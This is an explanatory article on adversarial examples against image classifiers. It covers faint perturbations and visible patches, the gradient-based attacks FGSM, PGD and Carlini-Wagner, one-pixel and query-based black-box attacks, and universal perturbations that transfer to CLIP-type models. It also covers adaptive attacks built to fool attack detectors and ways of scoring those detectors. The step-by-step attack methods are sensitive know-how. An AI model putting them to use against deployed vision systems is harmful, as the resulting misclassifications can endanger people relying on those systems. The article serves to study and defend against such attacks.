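# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: imperceptible perturbations, visible patches and the difficulty of detecting each

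## What is an adversarial example, and what does it do to an image classifier?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model get it wrong. An image classifier is a model that scores a picture against a fixed set of labels. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and alters it so that the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. The alteration can be a change to every pixel that is too faint for a person to notice, or a conspicuous printed sticker. Similar tricks got past spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two research groups independently found a systematic way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. No general remedy has followed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards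 and Technology, reports that stronger attacks have defeated many of the defences proposed in recent years.

### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in their Stanford course on computer vision, use a cat photograph of 800 × 600 pixels, which has 1.44 million numbers. Many image classifiers take smaller images, commonly 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software often divides each number by 255 first, so that all values lie between 0 and 1 and one step on the original scale becomes about 0.004.

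The classifier maps those 150,528 values to a list of scores, one per label. A final step usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people read the largest as the model's confidence in its answer. Because the numbers must add up to 1 over the given labels, an ordinary classifier cannot return "none of these" or flag that someone has tampered with the picture.

A classifier computes its scores from the image through a long chain of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training. Calculus gives the effect of a small change in the image on each score. For the "banana" score, it gives a number for each of the image's 150,528 values, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. An entry of 0.3 means that raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003, and an entry of −0.3 means that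 the same change lowers it by about as much. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient to locate objects in images. Its large entries mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most, and those pixels can be expected to lie on the object, so the gradient gives a rough map of where the banana is.

An attacker can use the same list, the gradient, to choose how to change each pixel value. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is simply the weights and is the same for every image. A deep network's gradient is accurate only near the current image, so many attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. This takes little computing power because it uses the method engineers already use for training, except that the attack adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

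### One photograph, altered in two ways

For *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table and gave the picture to VGG16, an image classifier of the mid-2010s. It classified the picture as "banana" with 97% confidence. An attacker can make the classifier give a wrong answer in two quite different ways.

One way to make an adversarial example is to change every value in the image by a tiny amount, up or down depending on the gradient. Each of the image's 150,528 values might change by one, so that a red value of 131 becomes 130 or 132. Side by side, the original and the altered picture look the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave it. They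 changed each value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation, and the largest change an attacker may make is the perturbation budget, usually written ε.

Brown and colleagues used the other method, an adversarial patch, which can change pixel values by any amount but only within one region of the image. They laid a printed sticker on the table and took the photograph again, and VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view. If a sticker like theirs fills a 50 × 50 pixel square in one corner of a 224 × 224 image, it can set each of the 7,500 values in that square, about 5% of the total, to anything from 0 to 255, while the rest stay unchanged.

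Whether both pictures count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, treat the human observer as a second classifier. Write $f_1$ for the model, $f_2$ for the person, $x$ for the original image and $x^*$ for the altered one. Then $x^*$ is adversarial if

$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x^*), \qquad f_2(x) = f_2(x^*),$$

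and if, in addition, the two images lie within some small distance δ of each other as the person perceives them. The nudged photograph meets all three conditions. The photograph with the sticker meets the first two, since anyone asked about the fruit on the table would still answer "banana", but it strains the third, because the person sees perfectly well that something has been added. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues avoids the difficulty by setting no limit on size: any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave will do. That broader sense is the useful one here, since it admits patches.

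Both alterations are evasion attacks, meaning that they change the input to a trained model but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the training process so that the resulting model is faulty.

The sticker is obvious to a person, yet a machine may let it through without raising an alarm. This is partly because, as Brown and colleagues point out, many models run with nobody checking each input, and a passer-by who does notice the patch may take it for art. Human eyesight is also a poor guide to what a program can detect. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network to recognise perturbations that people can hardly see, and it did so surprisingly well, at least against attacks like those it had trained on. A program may pick up traces of such perturbations but treat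 the sticker as one more colourful object in the scene.

### The discoveries of 2013

The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004 and dispute the common belief that it began with the discovery that deep networks were vulnerable. In 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Gradient-based attacks, introduced in 2013, made the search for such changes systematic and extended it to nonlinear models.

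*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; put online in 2017) illustrated the method on handwritten digits. Each digit was a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels (784 values), and the target was a linear classifier trained on 100 examples to tell "3" from "7". Starting from a correctly classified "3", the attack followed the gradient downhill, changing the image by a total of 10 grey levels at each step, up to a limit of 5,000. Turning an all-black image white would take about 200,000. The classifier soon classified the digit as a "7", although the image only weakly resembled one.

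Their main experiment tested classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords, rather than image classifiers. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack that made the file more like legitimate ones, it worked again. A model can therefore appear robust merely because one particular attack has stalled, and many later evaluations of defences have mistaken this for real robustness.

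In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in deep networks trained on photographs, and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that would make the network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one demonstration, AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, labelled a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes too small to see.

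Szegedy and colleagues also found that random noise does far less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the figures hardly legible still left 51% of them correctly classified, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Some adversarial examples computed for one model also cause errors in another, so an attacker may not need access to the model under attack. Perturbations computed for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20% of the images when given to a network with layers of 100 units, where larger random noise caused none.

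### Three models behind one street camera

Research on attacks involves three kinds of model that are easy to confuse. A camera above a road junction might capture a frame showing a cyclist, a parked van and a stop sign.

An image classifier returns scores for a picture as a whole. Given the part of the frame around a stop sign, it might return "stop sign" at 98%. An object detector takes the entire frame, draws a box around each thing it finds and labels it as, for example, a cyclist, van or stop sign. An attack detector returns a single number for the frame, an estimate of how likely it is that someone has tampered with the input. Metzen and colleagues built one by attaching a small network to an image classifier, and trained it on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. They suggest that a partly autonomous vehicle could respond to a high number by switching off the automation and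 calling for a human.

If someone puts a patch on a road sign, an image classifier may misclassify the sign as "speed limit", while an object detector may mislabel the box around it or draw no box. An attack detector, if it works, flags the attack. Papers tend to call both object detectors and attack detectors "detectors", although success against one type of model is little evidence of success against another. Vassilev and colleagues consider object detectors harder to attack than image classifiers because the attacker has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes at once.

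### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to see how the system fares in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some black-box attackers send the model pictures and learn from its outputs. Others build the attack on a model of their own and rely on it working on the target too, as Brown and colleagues did when they computed a patch on four image classifiers and tried it on a fifth. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows that an image model's inputs are pixels, and can guess from its task what sort of pictures it was trained on.

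An adaptive attack takes the defence into account as well. If an attack detector guards the classifier, the attacker looks for an image that fools both. Metzen and colleagues show how little this changes the procedure. An ordinary attacker pushes up the classifier's error, $J_{\text{cls}}$. Their adaptive attacker pushes up

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}} + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}},$$

where $J_{\text{det}}$ is the error of the attack detector on the same image and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort goes into each. At σ = 0 the attacker ignores the attack detector. Metzen and colleagues note that this presumes a good deal of access, since the users of a system often get to see the classifier's answers but seldom those of the attack detector.

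### How to score an attack detector

An attack detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. In this example, which uses invented figures, the operator tries three thresholds on a test set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images.

| Alarm threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
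|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 600 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2 (lenient) | 980 | 300 | 98% | 30% |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the attack detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Neither rate is useful alone, since a detector that flags every image has a true-positive rate of 100%. Both also depend on the test set. If the 1,000 attacked images came from attackers who did not know about the detector, the 90% in the middle row does not apply to an adaptive attack.

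To compare attack detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). If each attacked image is paired with each clean one, which gives a million pairs, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the attacked image has the higher score. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. Straight lines through the points for the three thresholds in the table give an AUC of about 96%.

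A high AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no operator would tolerate, such as one that flags 30% of clean images. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem in their PDF experiments by fixing the false-positive rate at 0.5% and reporting the share of malicious files that still got through.

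## How are attacks on visual classifiers sorted into kinds?

Researchers sort evasion attacks by five properties: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, where the change is made, how many images it has to work on, and what limits the change. These properties are largely independent. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker is designed to produce a chosen label, works on many images and is placed in the physical scene, but an attacker could also compute a sticker for one photograph and paste it into the file. The limit on the change needs the most care because the usual words for it, "imperceptible" and "patch", describe different things.

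### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, as Brown and colleagues chose "toaster". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, study only targeted attacks, because an attacker who wants any wrong label can run a targeted attack for each one and keep the result that changes the image least. Some labels are harder to produce than others, so they report results for a random label, the easiest label and the hardest.

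A single device can serve either goal. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early physical attack on face recognition in which printed eyeglass frames let the wearer either escape recognition or pass for someone else.

An attacker can also stop an object detector from drawing a box around a real object, such as a pedestrian standing in the road, or make it draw a box around an object that isn't there.

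### What the attacker knows

An attacker without white-box access can compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested patches that other researchers had computed on three older image classifiers on seven other classifiers. The accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 78% to 46%, but that of ViT-B/16 fell only from 85% to 83%. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into tiles and relates them to one another. Transfer is therefore unreliable when the attacker does not know what kind of network the target uses.

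Attackers can instead query the target model and, if it returns scores, see whether each change helps. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack of this kind. Each candidate change is a list of five numbers that give the position of one pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 candidates, makes 400 variations on them in each round, and keeps a variation if it does better than the candidate it came from. It runs for at most 100 rounds, which takes about 40,000 queries.

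If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns less from each query, because most small changes to the image leave the label the same. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

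A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence cannot hold up better against the strongest white-box attack than against the strongest black-box one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that some papers report that result, so their white-box attacks must have been poor. Likewise, a defence that seems to do better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones must have been tested with a poor untargeted attack.

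### Where the change enters, and how many images it must work on

A digital attack edits the image file, so the attacker controls the exact pixel values that the model receives. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene and a camera produces the pixel values. In a well-known example, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs. The camera's angle and distance and the lighting all affect what the model receives, so a perturbation computed for one exact file may fail in a physical attack. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes Brown and colleagues' method as applying the patch to an image at a given location and under a given set of transformations, so that the patch has to work across all of them.

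An attack may also be made for one image or for many. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tried both against the image classifier Inception v3, using a square patch of 42 × 42 pixels near the corner of a 299 × 299 image, or about 2% of its area. They first computed a separate patch for each image and position, allowing pixel values outside the range of a real image. In roughly three-quarters of the trials, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label with at least 90% confidence, but moving the patch by a single pixel was enough to restore the original label.

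They then computed universal patches, using a random image and a random position at every step. When they restricted the patches to valid pixel values and placed them on 100 new images, the classifier ranked the chosen label first in 74% of attempts. A universal perturbation can also cover the whole picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found faint patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and Vassilev and colleagues note that these patterns transfer between network designs.

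### Three measures of a small change

Suppose that a grey image has only three pixels, with the values $x = (100, 150, 200)$, and that an attacker changes it to $x' = (103, 150, 196)$. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x = (3, 0, -4)$. Three measures of its size are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| = 4$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \sqrt{9 + 0 + 16} = 5$$

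$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 = 2$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L0 norm counts the values that changed. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling the perturbation does not double it. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than separate colour values, so a pixel whose red, green and blue all change counts once.

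Each norm suits a different kind of attack. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel value up or down by ε, so the perturbation's L∞ norm is ε. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm. Su and colleagues changed only one pixel, giving an L0 norm of one, but did not limit how much it changed.

The choice of norm matters a great deal in a full-sized image. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing all 150,528 values by one step gives an L2 norm of about 388, while turning a single black pixel white gives about 442. The two changes are similar in L2, but their L∞ norms are 1 and 255, and their L0 norms, counted in pixels, are 50,176 and 1.

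None of the three norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would spot. If the three-pixel image shifts to the right and its first value repeats to fill the gap, it becomes $(100, 100, 150)$. The L∞ norm of that change is 50, more than ten times that of the first perturbation.

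### How a patch differs

For a patch, the limit is on the place of the change and not on its size, so the attacker writes it as a mask $m$, a grid of the same shape as the image with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. If $p$ is the content of the patch, the altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With the mask $m = (0, 0, 1)$ and a black patch, the three-pixel image becomes $(100, 150, 0)$. The first two pixels keep their values, and the third loses its old value entirely. This is the formula that Karmon and colleagues use, and it describes a replacement, whereas the faint attacks add something to what is already there.

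A patch also obeys an L0 limit, since it can change no more pixels than its mask has ones. But an attacker bound only by an L0 limit has the considerable advantage of being able to change pixels anywhere in the image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares these scattered attacks on current models. When an existing gradient-based attack was allowed to change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, the ImageNet classifier XCiT still classified only 30.5% of test images correctly. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses the gradient to suggest pixels but keeps a change only if it actually makes the model do worse. In 17 of 18 settings, it beat the standard combination of three attacks or came within one percentage point of it.

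### What people see and where the change lies

"Imperceptible" describes whether people can see a change to an image, and "patch" describes where the change is, so an attack can be both. *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Shen, Chen and Wang, 2020), for example, divides adversarial examples into imperceptible ones, unrecognisable ones (patterns that mean nothing to people but that a classifier labels confidently) and patches. A faint change inside one small square would belong to both the first and third classes.

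*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses a mask $M$ to confine faint noise $N$ to one region, so that $x' = x + N \odot M$. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. If the third entry is 0.1 instead of 1, the third pixel in the example becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, and the original shows through the patch.

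The one-pixel attack is also hard to classify. It changes the smallest possible area, and Su and colleagues present the small number of pixels as a way of keeping the change hidden. But the pixel may take any colour, and a bright dot on a dark background is easy to see, especially in the 32 × 32 pixel images they mostly used. Their best-known result, that one pixel could change the label of 68% of images, comes from a test set that already contained rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures. On the original test set, the figure was between 23% and 35%, depending on the network, and on the larger ImageNet pictures it was 16% for AlexNet.

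Resistance to attacks under one limit does not guarantee resistance under another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network may withstand the usual attacks but not the one-pixel attack, or the reverse. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, by Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), still lists the vulnerability of vision transformers to this attack as a topic for future research.

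A naturalistic patch, such as a picture of a dog printed on a shirt, is in plain view but gives nobody a reason to object. Kumar and Agarwal mention patches disguised as QR codes for the same purpose. "What people see" therefore covers both whether they notice the change and whether they find it suspicious. A passer-by has usually never seen the shirt without the dog, so they have nothing to compare it with.

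Whether a light-based attack is perceptible depends on whether a person is looking at the scene or the recording. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so an infrared lamp can leave a bright spot in the recorded image while the scene looks normal. A rolling-shutter camera reads its sensor row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves stripes across the frame. Someone standing in the street would call either attack imperceptible, even though it is obvious in the recording and its norm could be large.

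Shadows fit the mask because they are visible and lie in one region. However, the attacker cannot choose the pixels freely, because a shadow only darkens what is already there. A rotation fits neither the mask nor a small norm, because it moves nearly every pixel, even though it leaves the content unchanged. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe the usual solution, which is to limit the angle of rotation instead of the change in the pixels.

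Attacks that use written words fit this scheme least well. An image-and-text model labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, and a note reading "iPod" stuck to an apple can lead it to label the apple an iPod. The note is a patch if attacks are sorted by location, but the attacker has computed nothing, and anyone who can read can see what the trick is.

### The NIST scheme

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for NIST, the US standards institute, covers attacks on machine learning in general and takes its main divisions from computer security. It sorts attacks first by whether they happen during training or once the model is in use, and then by whether the attacker is trying to damage the availability of the system, the integrity of its answers or the privacy of its data and design. Feeding a model inputs chosen to slow it down, for example, is an attack on availability,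 even if every label is correct.

The scheme also lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, training labels, model, source code or test inputs, and the ability to query the model. It separately classifies the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. In the grey-box case, which falls between the other two, the attacker may know a network's design but not its weights. Adaptive attacks count as white-box.

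Under this scheme, an invisible perturbation and a printed sticker both count as evasion, because both damage integrity and require control of the test input. Universal and physical attacks appear as groups within white-box evasion, and black-box evasion has its own entry. The scheme works well for an organisation listing its risks, since evasion and data theft call for different precautions. It is less useful for choosing an attack detector, because it does not separate invisible perturbations from visible patches.

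### Does an attacker need to be invisible?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes, but found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Someone banned from a building needs a disguise that looks like a normal face to the guards, but it does not have to look like their own. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original to match. A thief with a stolen phone does not have to fool any person, only the phone's classifier.

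"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" especially criticises the use of the stop sign, the usual example in papers about small perturbations. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. The paper acknowledges that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer.

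Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of real attacks on a commercial system for recognising fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the system's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. This gives Gilmer and colleagues some support, but the sample would have excluded any attack that left the classifier certain of a wrong answer.

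The main reply is that small perturbations test the model, whether or not real attackers use them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that the norm-bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats. But the rules are exact, so researchers can compare results, and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. They also note that a deliberate search may find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers.)

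Mangal and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They add that nobody has a formula for whether two inputs mean the same thing to a person. A second model could be used to check this, but then the attacker would fool both models.

A model that passes the test may still be unsafe, as an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues suggests. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had broken within its stated L∞ limit and changed only the background of the images, leaving the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. Anyone could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy under this attack was zero. Drawing a random straight line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

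Both sides accept that small perturbations expose a real fault in a model and that fixing it would not stop an attacker with a sticker. They disagree about how much effort the small-perturbation problem deserves, which depends on whether its solutions help elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that these solutions did not seem to, but Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which they did. For anyone building an attack detector, Gilmer's view is the better practical guide, because an attacker who can make visible changes has no reason to stick to faint ones.

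### Ten attacks compared

The table classifies ten attacks along the five axes and shows whether people can see the change. The eyeglass frames were designed to fool face recognition systems, and the other nine attacks were designed to fool image classifiers.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Entry and scope | Limit on the change | Visible to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Any wrong label | White-box | File, one image | L∞ at most ε | No, if ε is small |
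| Carlini–Wagner attacks | Chosen label | White-box | File, one image | Smallest L0, L2 or L∞ found | Usually not |
| Universal perturbation | Any wrong label | White-box | File, many images | Small norm | Hardly |
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label or a chosen one | Label queries | File, one image | Smallest L2 found | Usually not |
| One-pixel attack | Any wrong label or a chosen one | Score queries | File, one image | One pixel, any colour | Sometimes, as a dot |
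| Gradient-guided Random Search | Any wrong label | White-box | File, one image | A set number of pixels, any colour | Sometimes, as specks |
| LaVAN | Chosen label | White-box | File, one image or many | Mask over about 2% of the image | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | Chosen label | White-box or transfer | Scene, many images | Mask, any position | Yes |
| Eyeglass frames | Escape recognition or pass for another person | White-box | Scene, one wearer | Area of the frames | Yes, as glasses |
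| Road-sign stickers | Wrong sign | White-box | Scene, one sign in many views | Areas of the stickers | Yes, as stickers |

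## How does a change too small to see alter the prediction?

A faint perturbation works because the classifier adds up the effects of the changes to every value in the image. Each effect is tiny, but an ordinary input has 150,528 values, and an attacker can make all the effects push the prediction in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear classifiers, where the effects add exactly, and then used it to build a fast attack on deep networks.

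### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier chooses between "banana" and "toaster". Its score is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A positive score means "toaster" and a negative score means "banana". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 2/255 (about 0.0078), which is two steps on the original scale of 0 to 255.

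Raising a value with a positive weight by the full ε adds only 0.000078 to the score, and so does lowering a value with a negative weight. If the attacker follows the sign of every weight, the total shift is

$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 11.8.$$

A score of −4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence in "banana" under the usual conversion from scores to confidence. The perturbation raises the score to 7.2, which corresponds to more than 99.9% confidence in "toaster".

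Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon \|w\|_2 = \frac{2}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03.$$

The ratio between the two shifts is about 388, the square root of the number of values. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could do so much more damage with a computed perturbation than with noise.

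If an image has $n$ values and the average size of a weight is $m$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of values, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. With the same $m$ and $\varepsilon$, a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, would allow a shift of only 0.24. This comparison assumes that the weights do not get smaller as the image gets larger.

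Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, hiding a message inside a picture. If the picture's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the whole picture typically shifts the score by about 2. The perturbation shifts it by 11.8, although the picture's values are on average 64 times as large as ε.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the argument on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by ε = 0.25, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. That shift is far larger than 2/255, but a person can still read the digits.

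### Three ways to compute the perturbation

For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the number that training reduces. It is large when the network, with weights θ, gives the correct label $y$ little confidence. If the gradient of the loss begins 0.3, −0.02, 0.001, the attacker changes the first three input values by +ε, −ε and +ε. The sizes of the entries don't matter because, under an L∞ limit, changing one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

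The method computes the gradient only once. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, it made a network misclassify 87% of the test images at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of almost 97% in the wrong labels. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε succeeds more often but may make the change easier to see, and that later researchers extended the method to aim for a chosen label and to take repeated steps.

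Projected gradient descent is the standard way to repeat the step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

It works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value up or down by a small step α.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the valid range. This is the projection, written Π.
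5. Repeat from step 2, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the best result.

Suppose a pixel starts at 131, can change by at most 8 (ε = 8) and moves by 2 at each step (α = 2). After four upward steps it reaches 139, and the projection cancels a fifth step because it would exceed the limit. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 137. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used steps of ε/4, with 50 steps in each of five restarts, or 250 gradient computations per image.

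Both methods fix the budget and look for the most damaging perturbation inside it. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. Because a label does not change gradually, Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a gap between scores that does:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

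$Z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, before the network converts its scores into confidences. If "banana" scores 9 and the target "toaster" scores 4, the second term is 5c. This term shrinks as the gap narrows and stops falling once "toaster" scores κ higher than "banana". After that, the search can lower the total only by making δ smaller. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

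When a classifier's confidence is so close to 100% that the gradient of that confidence is nearly zero, its raw scores still give a useful gradient. The near-zero gradient had stalled Biggio and colleagues' early attack on neural networks. Shen and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner's attack broke defensive distillation, a well-known defence at the time.

### One perturbation for every frame

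A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each one. An attacker who needs 250 gradient computations per frame may not keep up, and has to have the frame before starting. A universal perturbation avoids both problems. The attacker looks in advance for a single δ that raises the average loss over many images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

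The procedure resembles projected gradient descent, except that each step adds the same δ to every image in a new batch and updates δ using their average gradient. Once δ is found, attacking a frame takes one addition per pixel value, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the frame will show. But δ cannot fit any one image as closely as a perturbation made for that image alone.

Recent work has applied the idea to image-and-text models such as CLIP. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives the rule that makes it an image classifier:

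$$F(x) = \arg\max_{k} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x), E_T(y_k)\big).$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are the two networks, and sim is the cosine of the angle between their outputs. The rule picks the closest of the descriptions $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and the user can change these descriptions without retraining the model.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*X-Transfer Attacks*, 2025) computed universal perturbations with ε = 12/255 that push an altered image's embedding away from the original's. They used a pool of up to 64 image encoders as substitutes for the target. At each step, they favoured the encoders that the perturbation had fooled least so far. With a pool of 16, the computation took between 0.3 and 8 days on one graphics processor, depending on how many encoders they used per step, but an attacker needs to run it only once.

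They then tested the perturbations on nine CLIP-type models outside the pool. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the models lost, so a loss of 63.4% would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 26%.

| Encoders in the pool | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss on eight image collections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

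The best earlier universal perturbation in the comparison had an average loss of 51.6%. Results varied widely between collections. With the full pool, the loss was 89.4% on German traffic signs but 57.1% on STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes.

### Why perturbations transfer between models

In these tests the attacker never had access to the target models, so the perturbation had to transfer from other models. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation that lines up with the weights of one also lines up with those of another. Huang and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks, the older design, worked poorly on vision transformers, but those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional networks. Computing a perturbation on many models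 at once makes it depend less on the quirks of any one model.

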